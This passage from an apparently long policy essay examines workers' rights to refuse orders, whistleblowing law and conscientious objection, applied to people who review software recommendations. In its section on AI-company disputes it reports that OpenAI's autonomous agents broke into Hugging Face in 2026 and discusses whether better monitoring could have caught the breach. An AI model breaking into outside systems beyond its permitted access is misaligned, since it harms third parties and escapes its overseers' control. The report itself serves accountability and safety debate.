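There is also little data on how often American workers use their rights to refuse, and the figures here are predictions rather than counts. The Supreme Court expected that workers would not often need the right it upheld in the Whirlpool case. Before Congress passed the Follow the Rules Act, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that few new cases would follow. Even if whistleblower cases rose by 20 per cent, which it thought unlikely, it estimated that processing them would cost less than $500,000 a year.

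### Refusing alone

Deemer and Cornwell refused together, which may have made it easier. The best-known evidence on this comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the comparison condition, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

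In a variation that Milgram published in 1965, each participant sat with two more actors who pretended to help run the test. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of the 40 participants then went on to the maximum voltage.

Later critics have questioned these numbers. The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, argued that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Her criticisms weaken any claim about how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. They matter less for the difference between the two versions, unless doubt or pressure was more common in one of them.

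Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 challenges Milgram's finding more directly, because seeing one other person refuse had no statistically significant effect. Burger stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 63 per cent of those who had first seen someone refuse. Two people refusing may have more influence than one, or Milgram's effect may depend on the higher voltages that Burger did not use.

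American labour law also protects workers who refuse unsafe work together. The Supreme Court noted in the Whirlpool case that employees have a separate right to strike over safety. Ontario's rule about replacement workers helps too, because it stops an employer from quietly asking one worker after another until somebody agrees.

But people find it easier to refuse when others support them, whether or not the refusal is justified. Milgram's actors were right to stop, while the child welfare teams in Douglas County helped one another explain away scores that may have been correct.

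### What each rule decides

| Rule | Threshold | Who settles the dispute | The task meanwhile | If the objection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unsafe work | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury | A court, afterwards | Not regulated | The employer may discipline the worker if he was unreasonable or in bad faith |
| Ontario unsafe work | Reason to believe there is a danger, later "reasonable grounds" | The supervisor, then an inspector | A colleague may do it once informed | The worker returns to the task |
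| US unlawful orders | The order would break a law, rule or regulation | Usually a review board or court, afterwards | Not regulated | The agency may discipline the employee |
| German unlawful orders | Doubts about legality | Two levels of superior | Waits, except in an emergency | The official complies and the superior becomes responsible |

The thresholds partly reflect what a refusal does. In Germany, doubt is enough, because an objection only makes a superior reconsider. The American rules let people refuse outright and require more than doubt.

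### A lawful recommendation that may be wrong

Most doubtful recommendations don't endanger the reviewer or break any law. Suppose a council's software recommends ending home-care visits to a disabled man, which the rules allow. His caseworker has no moral objection to ending visits to people who no longer need them, but she thinks the software is wrong about this man and that he will not cope. She faces no physical danger, so neither rule on unsafe work helps her, and she can't claim that the order is illegal.

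If she has authority to override the recommendation, she can simply do so. If she lacks that authority, or is too unsure to use it, a version of remonstration would probably suit her better than a right to refuse. The earlier model of a reviewer's incentives helps to explain why. If she follows a wrong recommendation she faces a penalty *F*, and raising an objection costs her *c* in time and trouble. Suppose that after objecting she is no longer blamed, whatever her superior decides. Objecting then costs her less than staying silent when

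*p* > *c* / *F*,

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong.

| Invented figures | Threshold for overriding | Threshold for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| *F* = 10, *R* = 10, *c* = 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| *F* = 2, *R* = 10, *c* = 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The formula for objecting no longer includes *R*, the penalty for declining a correct recommendation, because the superior now makes the decision. The caseworker would therefore raise many doubts that she would not risk acting on alone. When the threshold is as low as 0.1, most of these doubts may be mistaken, so the council would need someone with time to read them. Staff might also object routinely to protect themselves. Asking for a specific reason, such as two recent falls missing from the software's data, would discourage this without demanding proof.

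The German choice of judge is less suitable. A superior two levels up can decide whether an order is legal, but he may know nothing about home care, and he may have set the savings target that made the caseworker hesitate. Case managers at naviHealth said that its doctors rejected most of their requests for longer stays. An experienced caseworker from another team would be closer to Ontario's inspector and much cheaper. She would have to answer within days, because a ruling five years later, as in the Whirlpool case, would not help a man who needs someone to get him out of bed.

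In the meantime the council should do whatever is easier to reverse. If it continues the visits for three days, it may provide three days of unnecessary care, whereas stopping them could put the man in hospital. If the software had instead recommended an urgent visit because he might have fallen, the caseworker should make the visit first and object afterwards. A rule that every objection suspends the recommendation would wrongly delay that visit.

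Ontario's rule that a replacement worker must be told about the refusal would also need changing for casework. On a factory floor, the replacement needs to know because he would be risking his own safety. A second caseworker doesn't face that risk, and she may judge the case more independently if she records her view before learning that a colleague objected. She should then see the objection, since it may contain a decisive fact.

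Finally, whoever confirms the recommendation should sign the decision and take responsibility for it. This would stop the council from blaming the caseworker for a decision she had opposed. But relieving people of responsibility can make it easier for them to do harm. Milgram's experimenter told participants who asked that he was responsible for what happened, and many of them continued. The caseworker should therefore keep the duty to speak up again if the man's condition changes.

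The council would also need to track the outcomes of objections. If the second caseworker confirms the software's recommendation every time, the procedure may only be shifting blame from one caseworker to another. Checking how a sample of people managed after their visits ended would help the council tell whether this is happening.

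## Whistleblowing protection and refusal

The caseworker who thinks a disabled man still needs home-care visits could also report the software to someone able to investigate it. Whistleblowing law may then protect her from retaliation, but it doesn't keep the man's visits going while someone considers her report.

### What counts as a protected report

Whistleblowing laws generally set four conditions for protection. The worker must disclose information, the information must concern a kind of wrongdoing or danger that the law covers, and she must give it to a recipient the law recognises. She must also have reasonable grounds for believing the information, but it doesn't have to be true.

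*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects current and former workers who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. It also protects anyone who helps a colleague to report. A worker can report to her employer or directly to an authority. She can usually go public only if those reports brought no proper response in time, if the danger is imminent, or if an authority would probably not deal with the matter or protect her.

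Suppose the council's software leaves out falls that are in the man's file. The directive does not cover poor decisions, so it would not cover a report saying only that the software is wrong about this man. But the caseworker may be describing a breach of data protection law if she reports that the council makes decisions from inaccurate health data.

### Proving retaliation

Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports gave his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him in February 2012, soon after he reported the pressure again, and said it was cutting costs.

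Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that prohibits listed companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud. An employee first has to show that he made a protected report, that the employer knew about it and then harmed him, and that the report was "a contributing factor" in the harm. JD Supra traces this test to AIR21, the airline law that also gave the Right to Override Act its burden of proof. The report need not be the main reason for the harm, so a few late arrivals on the employee's record would not defeat his claim.

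The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, while the ordinary civil standard requires only that it be more likely than not. If the evidence left a 60 per cent chance that UBS would have cut Murray's job anyway, the bank would win under the ordinary standard. Courts don't set a percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but 60 would almost certainly be too low.

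A jury found for Murray. He received $903,300 in damages and almost $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). *SOX whistleblowers need not prove retaliatory intent* (Sherry, 2024) explains that the justices found no such requirement in the statute and thought it incompatible with the shifting burden of proof.

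An employer can therefore break the law without being hostile to the whistleblower. The Court's example was a company that fires a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in a job without reporting duties. A manager who takes someone off reviewing "for her own good" after she reports a fault could also be breaking the law, if a statute with this test covers her report. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

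After the Supreme Court's ruling, the appeals court set the verdict aside again in February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost the job. This time it did so because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision.

### The EU's presumption

EU law requires the worker to prove less. Under Article 21(5) of the whistleblowing directive, in *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020), she only has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

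This spares her from having to connect the report to the dismissal, which was the hardest part of Murray's claim. But Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* warns that the phrase "duly justified grounds" encourages employers to look for sham reasons. Suppose a manager ignores lateness in everyone else but dismisses a caseworker for it after she reports him. He might argue that lateness is a justified ground. He would lose under the American test, because he would not have dismissed her without the report. The network wants national laws to follow the directive's preamble, which requires the employer to show that its action was not linked to the report in any way.

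### How often whistleblowers win

Most whistleblowing claims can fail even when the burden of proof favours the employee. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied the first three years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to an administrative judge. These figures are old and leave out settlements, so they are a poor guide to a claim brought now.

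Moberly explains that judges rejected most claims on legal grounds, for instance because the employee had missed a deadline or worked for a company the Act didn't cover. In these cases, the employers never had to justify themselves. Who a law covers, and for what, can therefore matter more than its burden of proof.

Even when it works as planned, the whistleblowing process is too slow to help a caseworker who has to decide within days whether to follow a recommendation. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint goes to the Labor Department first, and the employee can move it to a federal court if the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days. Under the EU directive, an employer has up to three months after acknowledging a report to tell the worker what it has done about it.

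### Paying people to report

Laws against retaliation at best put a whistleblower back where she was before she reported, but some American programmes also pay her. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can usually receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

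There is some evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblower awards under the False Claims Act are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

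A whistleblower award has to be large to outweigh the risk of retaliation. Suppose a report has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a $10 million sanction, of which the whistleblower would get 20 per cent. Her expected award is $40,000. If reporting also carries a 20 per cent chance of losing $300,000 in earnings, her expected loss is $60,000, so on average she is better off staying silent. She would break even if a retaliation claim recovered a third of those earnings.

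Whistleblower awards set as a percentage of fines would rarely reach someone who reports bad recommendations. A council that wrongly ends a man's home care, for example, may pay no fine. A flat payment would avoid this problem but could attract many weak reports.

### Refusing to take part

Some whistleblowing statutes protect people who refuse to take part in illegal activity, as well as those who report it. In a guide to Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, Smith (2026) calls it the state's principal whistleblower protection. The section applies to almost every employer in the state. It protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, and subsection (c) protects those who refuse to participate in an activity that "would result in" a violation of a law or regulation.

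Wallen Lawson relied on both kinds of protection. He looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores, and said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had asked for, so PPG would not have to buy back unsold stock. Lawson complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. It later fired Lawson, citing missed performance goals.

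A federal judge rejected Lawson's whistleblowing claim because he had not shown that PPG was using his missed sales goals as a pretext for firing him. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. Under the state's contributing-factor test, he had to show only that his whistleblowing contributed to his firing. PPG then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The same test would apply to an employer that marks reviewers down for missing a target if they had also reported illegal conduct.

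California protects a mistaken report better than a mistaken refusal. An employee who reports an activity needs only reasonable cause to believe that it breaks the law. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that an employee who relies on subsection (c), which covers refusals, must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. Federal employees who refuse orders they believe are unlawful face a similar risk.

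Suppose a recruiter refuses to send out rejections because she thinks the scoring software discriminates against older applicants. If a court later finds that the software did not discriminate, subsection (c) will not help her. She would be safer if she also wrote to her manager explaining why she thought the rejections were illegal. That message would be a protected report, so her employer could not lawfully punish her for sending it, though it would not give her a right to keep refusing.

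### From OpenAI's exit agreements to SB 53

Staff at AI companies may see a serious danger that breaks no law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to disparage it, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal acts when many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

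California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this complaint. It covers "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest AI models. A developer may not punish certain employees for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the developer has broken no law. The developer also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure.

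Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

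This part of the law protects only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. An engineer on another team who came across the same danger might not be covered. Tech Policy Press calls the definition unprecedented, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary ambiguous, so some employees will have to report before they know whether they are protected.

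Section 1102.5 still protects other employees, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms, but only when they report illegality. That now covers more, because SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If a company's framework requires a test before release and a manager tells an engineer to skip it, she can report a suspected violation of law and, under subsection (c), can probably refuse to take part.

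Protection also depends on who receives the report. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The list does not include journalists or outside research groups, so it is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public.

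### EU and federal coverage of AI

The EU whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, opened a channel where people can report suspected breaches anonymously and receive replies.

The channel is more useful to an employee of a model developer than to a reviewer in a job centre. If the reviewer's employer gives her no real authority over the software, she probably has no breach of the AI Act's human oversight duties to report until those postponed duties take effect. She might still have a GDPR breach to report.

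Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whether or not their jobs involved safety. It would cover reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public.

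In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it.

Federal legislation could also change California's position. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a June 2026 draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year bar on state laws about developing AI models. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the largest models with federal rules. The effect on employees would depend on whether Congress also enacts whistleblower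 protection at least as strong as SB 53's.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Section 1102.5 | Almost all employees in California | Suspected breach of any law |
| EU directive | Current and former workers | Breach of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | Breach of federal law, security weakness, or failure to respond to a public danger |

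### Disputes in 2026

In June 2026 the engineer Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's company xAI for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that an xAI co-founder rejected his proposals for safeguards on the company's chatbot, Grok, and fired him just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. These are only allegations, and xAI did not immediately comment.

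Kim says he was fired in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. In his complaint, he says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" the company would commit unlawful acts. That wording fits a law like section 1102.5, which protects a warning about danger only if it is also a warning about illegality.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters who receives a disclosure. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own for long periods, broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside group it had allowed to examine the incident, but gave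 him nothing in writing. Balesni said he had heard a similar reason. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove.

OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

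SB 53 might not help them if OpenAI fired them for talking to METR, even if the company's stated reasons were false, because METR is not a listed recipient. Their position would be stronger if a protected report to a manager had also contributed to the firing. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and a court could ask for the details that Korbak says he never received.

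The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

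News coverage and lawsuits don't reliably show how often people use official channels, because an anonymous report that works may never become public. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about whistleblowers' reports each year from 2027.

### Reporting and overriding compared

The House members' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

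The employees were questioning how the company ran all its tests, and no override could have changed that. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors knowing what had happened, so the replay probably overstates how well they would have worked. Still, it suggests that better monitoring might have given staff time to intervene, if executives had acted on the warning.

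An ordinary office can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a fault affects 200 of the recommendations that a national agency's reviewers handle each month. In one case, the reviewers notice and override half of the faulty recommendations. In another, they override none, but one reviewer reports the fault and the agency fixes it after six months.

| Invented figures | Errors avoided in year one | Errors avoided in year two |
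|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 1,200 of 2,400 | 1,200 of 2,400 |
| Report only | 1,200 of 2,400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |
| Both | 1,800 of 2,400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

Reporting the fault does more good in the long run, but only overriding helps people in the first six months. The figures hold only if the agency believes the reviewer. If each reviewer sees one faulty case every few months, she may take it for an ordinary mistake, and her evidence will look weak to anyone she tells.

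Reporting law fits ordinary reviewers least well here, because it relies on one person to recognise a pattern, connect it to a breach of law and take a personal risk to reveal it. An agency that collects reasons for overrides, as the Home Office does, could find the same pattern without any reviewer having to become a whistleblower.

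## Conscientious objection

A conscientious objector asks for a personal exemption from something that her job or her country lawfully requires. She doesn't have to show that the act is wrong for anybody else. The exemption may be all she wants, whereas a whistleblower usually wants someone to correct a wrong.

A midwife who refuses to assist in abortions may well think her colleagues should refuse too, but her claim to an exemption doesn't depend on persuading them. Courts and employers therefore ask whether she is sincere and whether patients will still get care without her, not whether she is right about abortion.

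### Military service

Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness in Armenia, refused military service and offered to do civilian work instead, but Armenia had no such alternative at the time. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, and he served about ten and a half months (Gyulumyan, 2011, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gyulumyan*).

European human rights law had long given objectors little protection. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of conscience, but the article on forced labour mentions objectors only "in countries where they are recognised". The body that then screened cases took this to mean each state could decide whether to recognise them. Strasbourg Observers (2011) traces this reading to the case of Grandrath, a Jehovah's Witness in Germany who refused both military and civilian service. A first panel of judges applied the same reading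 to Bayatyan's case in 2009 and ruled against him, as ICLRS's *Grand Chamber Judgment Issued in Bayatyan v. Armenia* explains.

In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights reversed the Court's earlier position and held that Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights can protect an objector by itself. It found that Armenia had violated the article. Most European states already accommodated objectors by then, which made it hard for Armenia to argue that it needed to imprison them.

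Article 9 protects objectors only if they have a sincere and deeply held religious belief, or another conviction of "sufficient cogency, seriousness, consistency and importance", in the words of Law and Pluralism's *Tsaturyan v. Armenia*, a summary of a later case. The test concerns how someone holds a belief, not whether it is true. Members of a church known for refusing military service can meet it more easily. In *Dyagilev v. Russia* (2020), the Court accepted Russia's decision to turn down a man who had offered little more than a CV and a letter of recommendation as evidence of his pacifism.

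Alternative service reduces the need to judge sincerity, because someone who only wants to avoid work gains less by pretending to object. Armenia later introduced a version that lasted 42 months, compared with 24 in the army. The extra 18 months would discourage false claims, but sincere objectors had to serve them too. In *Adyan v. Armenia* (2017), the Court found another violation, partly because the service was so long and partly because the military helped supervise it.

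American law has not protected people who object only to a particular war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the draft exemption to those who oppose all war. It noted that objections to one war can rest on political judgements and changing facts, which draft boards would struggle to assess fairly. A man who refuses one war because he thinks it unjust is closer than a pacifist to a reviewer who overrides one recommendation, since new information could change his mind.

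### How far "participation" reaches

Under section 4 of the UK's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to "participate in any treatment authorised by this Act" to which they have a conscientious objection. The objector has to prove the objection if the matter reaches court. The exemption does not apply to treatment needed to save a pregnant woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health.

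The main ruling on the word "participate" is the UK Supreme Court's *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and another* (2014). Miss Doogan and Mrs Wood, both Catholic midwives, coordinated a labour ward with about 6,000 births and just under 60 abortions a year. They had told their employer of their objection when they started on the ward, in 1988 and 1992, and for years colleagues took over the tasks they refused. When the health board reorganised its maternity services, the two midwives feared the number of abortions on the ward would rise.

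The hospital did not make the two women care for these patients directly, but it required them to delegate to, supervise and support the midwives who did. The women believed that any involvement made them accomplices. A Scottish appeal court ruled that the exemption covered all of this work, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale held that treatment begins with the drugs that induce labour, normally ends with delivery and includes the care in between, and that participating means taking part in a "hands-on" capacity. She thought Parliament was unlikely to have had managers, caterers and cleaners in mind.

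The judges then went through 13 of the coordinators' tasks. Some of the distinctions were very fine.

| Task during or before an abortion | Does section 4 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Taking the call that books the patient in | No |
| Assigning a midwife to her | No |
| Making sure that the midwife gets a break | No |
| Looking after the patient during that break | Yes |
| Passing on the midwife's view that something is wrong | No |
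| Forming that view herself | Yes |
| Assisting with a forceps delivery | Yes |

The ruling gives hospitals a rule they can apply, but it differs from the midwives' idea of complicity. The judges left open whether equality or human rights law might still require the hospital to make reasonable adjustments. They also said that an objector's duty of care includes passing the patient to a colleague who doesn't share her objection. They had no evidence about how a broader or narrower exemption would affect abortion services, so they decided the case on the wording of the Act.

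### The American and Swedish approaches

The US Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, date from 1973, the year the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. They bar hospitals that receive certain federal funds from discriminating against staff who refuse, because of religious beliefs or moral convictions, to perform or assist in an abortion or sterilisation. The amendments also protect staff who have performed these procedures lawfully. California's vetoed AB 2575 would similarly have protected nurses whether they overrode software or relied on it.

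The Amendments have no express exception for emergencies and no duty to refer the patient, so as written they protect objectors more than section 4 does. However, they are harder to enforce. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, a New York nurse, said that her hospital had forced her to assist in an abortion in 2009. The next year, a federal appeals court held that the Amendments did not let her sue, which left enforcement to the government.

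Sweden gives midwives no such exemption. Two women's clinics offered Ellinor Grimmark work and withdrew the offers when she said her Christian faith prevented her from performing abortions, according to Law & Religion UK's *Conscientious objection to participating in abortion* (2020). Verfassungsblog (2015) adds that she lost funding for her studies, and that another hospital revoked an offer after learning that she had complained to the Equality Ombudsman. If that is right, at least one employer not only refused an exemption but punished her for complaining.

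After losing in Sweden, Grimmark took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, where a committee of three judges declared it inadmissible (*Ellinor Grimmark against Sweden*, 2020). The Court accepted that Sweden had interfered with her freedom of religion, but thought the country could require midwives to perform all their duties in order to provide abortions nationwide. Grimmark had also chosen the profession and applied for these posts knowing what they involved, whereas Bayatyan was conscripted.

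Strasbourg Observers (2020) describes this decision and a similar one, *Steen v. Sweden*, as the Court's first on refusing abortion duties at work. Corsalini criticises the Court for not properly weighing the midwives' claim to equal treatment against Sweden's duty to provide abortions. In a fuller judgment, the Court could have considered whether a clinic with plenty of other midwives needed Grimmark to perform abortions. The decision allows countries to refuse exemptions but does not require them to.

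### When most doctors object

Italy has the opposite problem. Its abortion law exempts staff who declare an objection in advance, and 57.1 per cent of gynaecologists had done so in 2023, down from 60.5 per cent the year before, according to the health ministry's latest report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026). Of 535 hospitals and clinics with a maternity or gynaecology ward, 327 performed abortions, but in Campania only 18 of 66 did.

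A few exemptions are easy to accommodate, but the difficulty grows quickly as their number rises. Suppose a hospital has ten gynaecologists and puts two of them on duty at random.

| Objectors among the ten | Chance that both doctors on duty object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 9 | 80% |

A hospital can avoid this by planning the rota around willing doctors, as long as it has some. In the small region of Molise, 90.9 per cent of gynaecologists objected in 2022, according to AOGOI, an Italian gynaecologists' association. One hospital there performed all 260 of the region's abortions in 2023. The ministry calculates that this was 5.9 a week for each non-objecting gynaecologist, based on 44 working weeks, which implies that there was only one. If she fell ill, the region would have to bring in someone else or send women away.

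The ministry suggests that any difficulties in the service come from poor organisation within regions, not from objectors. Nationally, willing gynaecologists average only 0.8 abortions a week each, and their number has risen by 34.9 per cent since 2014 while abortions have fallen. Eleven hospitals performed abortions in 2023 without a willing gynaecologist on their own staff, which the ministry attributes to visiting doctors. The law requires hospitals to provide the service in any case and regions to move staff if necessary.

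Waiting times partly support the ministry's position. In Molise, 91.5 per cent of women had the abortion within two weeks of getting the necessary document, compared with 80.4 per cent nationally. But these figures exclude women who gave up. Only 0.8 per cent of the region's abortions took place after 12 weeks, compared with 6.6 per cent nationally, so some women who need a later one may have to travel. National averages are also of little use to a woman whose nearest hospital does not offer the service. AOGOI (2026) notes large differences even between hospitals in the same province.

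### Savulescu, Wicclair and Sulmasy

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that a doctor's personal values should not determine what care patients get, and that anyone unwilling to provide lawful and beneficial care should choose another job. He imagined an intensive care doctor who won't treat people over 70 because he thinks they have already had a fair share of life. Hardly anyone would exempt this doctor, and Savulescu saw no good reason to be more generous to religious convictions. He would allow some objections that do not make the service worse or less fair. In 2017 he and Udo Schuklenk proposed removing the right to object, choosing willing candidates for the relevant specialties, and letting people outside the medical profession provide some of these services.

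Mark Wicclair defends a compromise in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011). He argues that hospitals have a reason to accommodate clinicians who object, because making them act against their deepest convictions damages their moral integrity. But he thinks hospitals should do so only if patients still get information and timely care, and if accommodation does not overburden colleagues or the hospital.

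Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and philosopher, wants stronger protection for doctors who object. In *What is conscience and why is respect for it so important?* (2008), he describes conscience as a commitment to act morally, together with the judgement that a particular act would violate it. Because anyone's moral judgement can be mistaken, he argues for tolerating people who judge differently. In 2017 he argued that a state licence does not oblige a doctor to provide every lawful service in her field, though he accepts some limits on refusal.

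Suppose the only gynaecologist in Molise willing to perform abortions retires, and the best applicant for her post objects to abortion. Savulescu would turn the applicant down. Wicclair would probably appoint her, but only if a doctor from a neighbouring region could reliably provide abortions without delay. Sulmasy would probably say that the region should not exclude her for her convictions and must find a willing doctor some other way. If it can't, women have to travel for lawful care because of someone else's beliefs, which is hard to defend.

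Savulescu's position looks weaker in a hospital where nine other doctors are willing to perform the procedure, because excluding the one who objects helps no patient. It also assumes that the law is a good guide to what doctors should do. Sweden and several other countries sterilised people under coercive laws for decades. If the medical profession had admitted only people willing to perform every lawful procedure, fewer doctors would have been prepared to refuse.

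Wicclair's compromise handles both hospitals sensibly, but it makes each doctor's exemption depend on how many of her colleagues also object. A hospital might exempt its third objector but refuse its eighth, even if she is just as sincere. A hospital could reduce this unfairness by filling its next vacancies with willing doctors instead of withdrawing exemptions it has already given.

### How an override differs

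A reviewer who overrides a recommendation claims that it is wrong in this case, and someone else can usually check that claim. In the home-care example, a colleague can open the man's file to see whether the software left out two recent falls. If there were no falls, the caseworker should reconsider.

Another caseworker might refuse because she believes no machine should help decide who gets care. Corrected data would not change her mind, and she would object just as much if the software recommended more visits for the man. Her manager could tell the two refusals apart by asking each caseworker what new fact would lead them to accept the recommendation.

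Some refusals combine a conviction with a factual claim. A pharmacist may refuse to sell emergency contraception because she believes that it ends a pregnancy and that ending a pregnancy is wrong. Researchers can test the first belief by studying how the drug works, but nobody can check the second.

### Professionals who refuse to use AI

Some employees now object to using AI at all. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that in May 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large tech-entertainment company in North Carolina, obtained a religious exemption from using AI tools. Maus, a Unitarian Universalist, argued that AI conflicted with her faith's belief in the worth of every person, and she also raised ethical and environmental concerns. According to Gizmodo, she told Business Insider that she now writes and reviews her code by hand. Her employer's decision does not bind other companies.

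Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship. According to HR Dive, since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy*, employers have had to show a substantial burden on their business, a stricter test than before. If an employee objects to using AI on religious grounds, her employer would also have to consider whether she needs it for the essential parts of her job. Lawyers compare these objections with the case of a coal miner at Consol Energy who refused to clock in with a hand scanner because he associated it with the Antichrist. HR Dive notes that the company could have let him record his hours another way, as it had already let workers with injured hands use a keypad.

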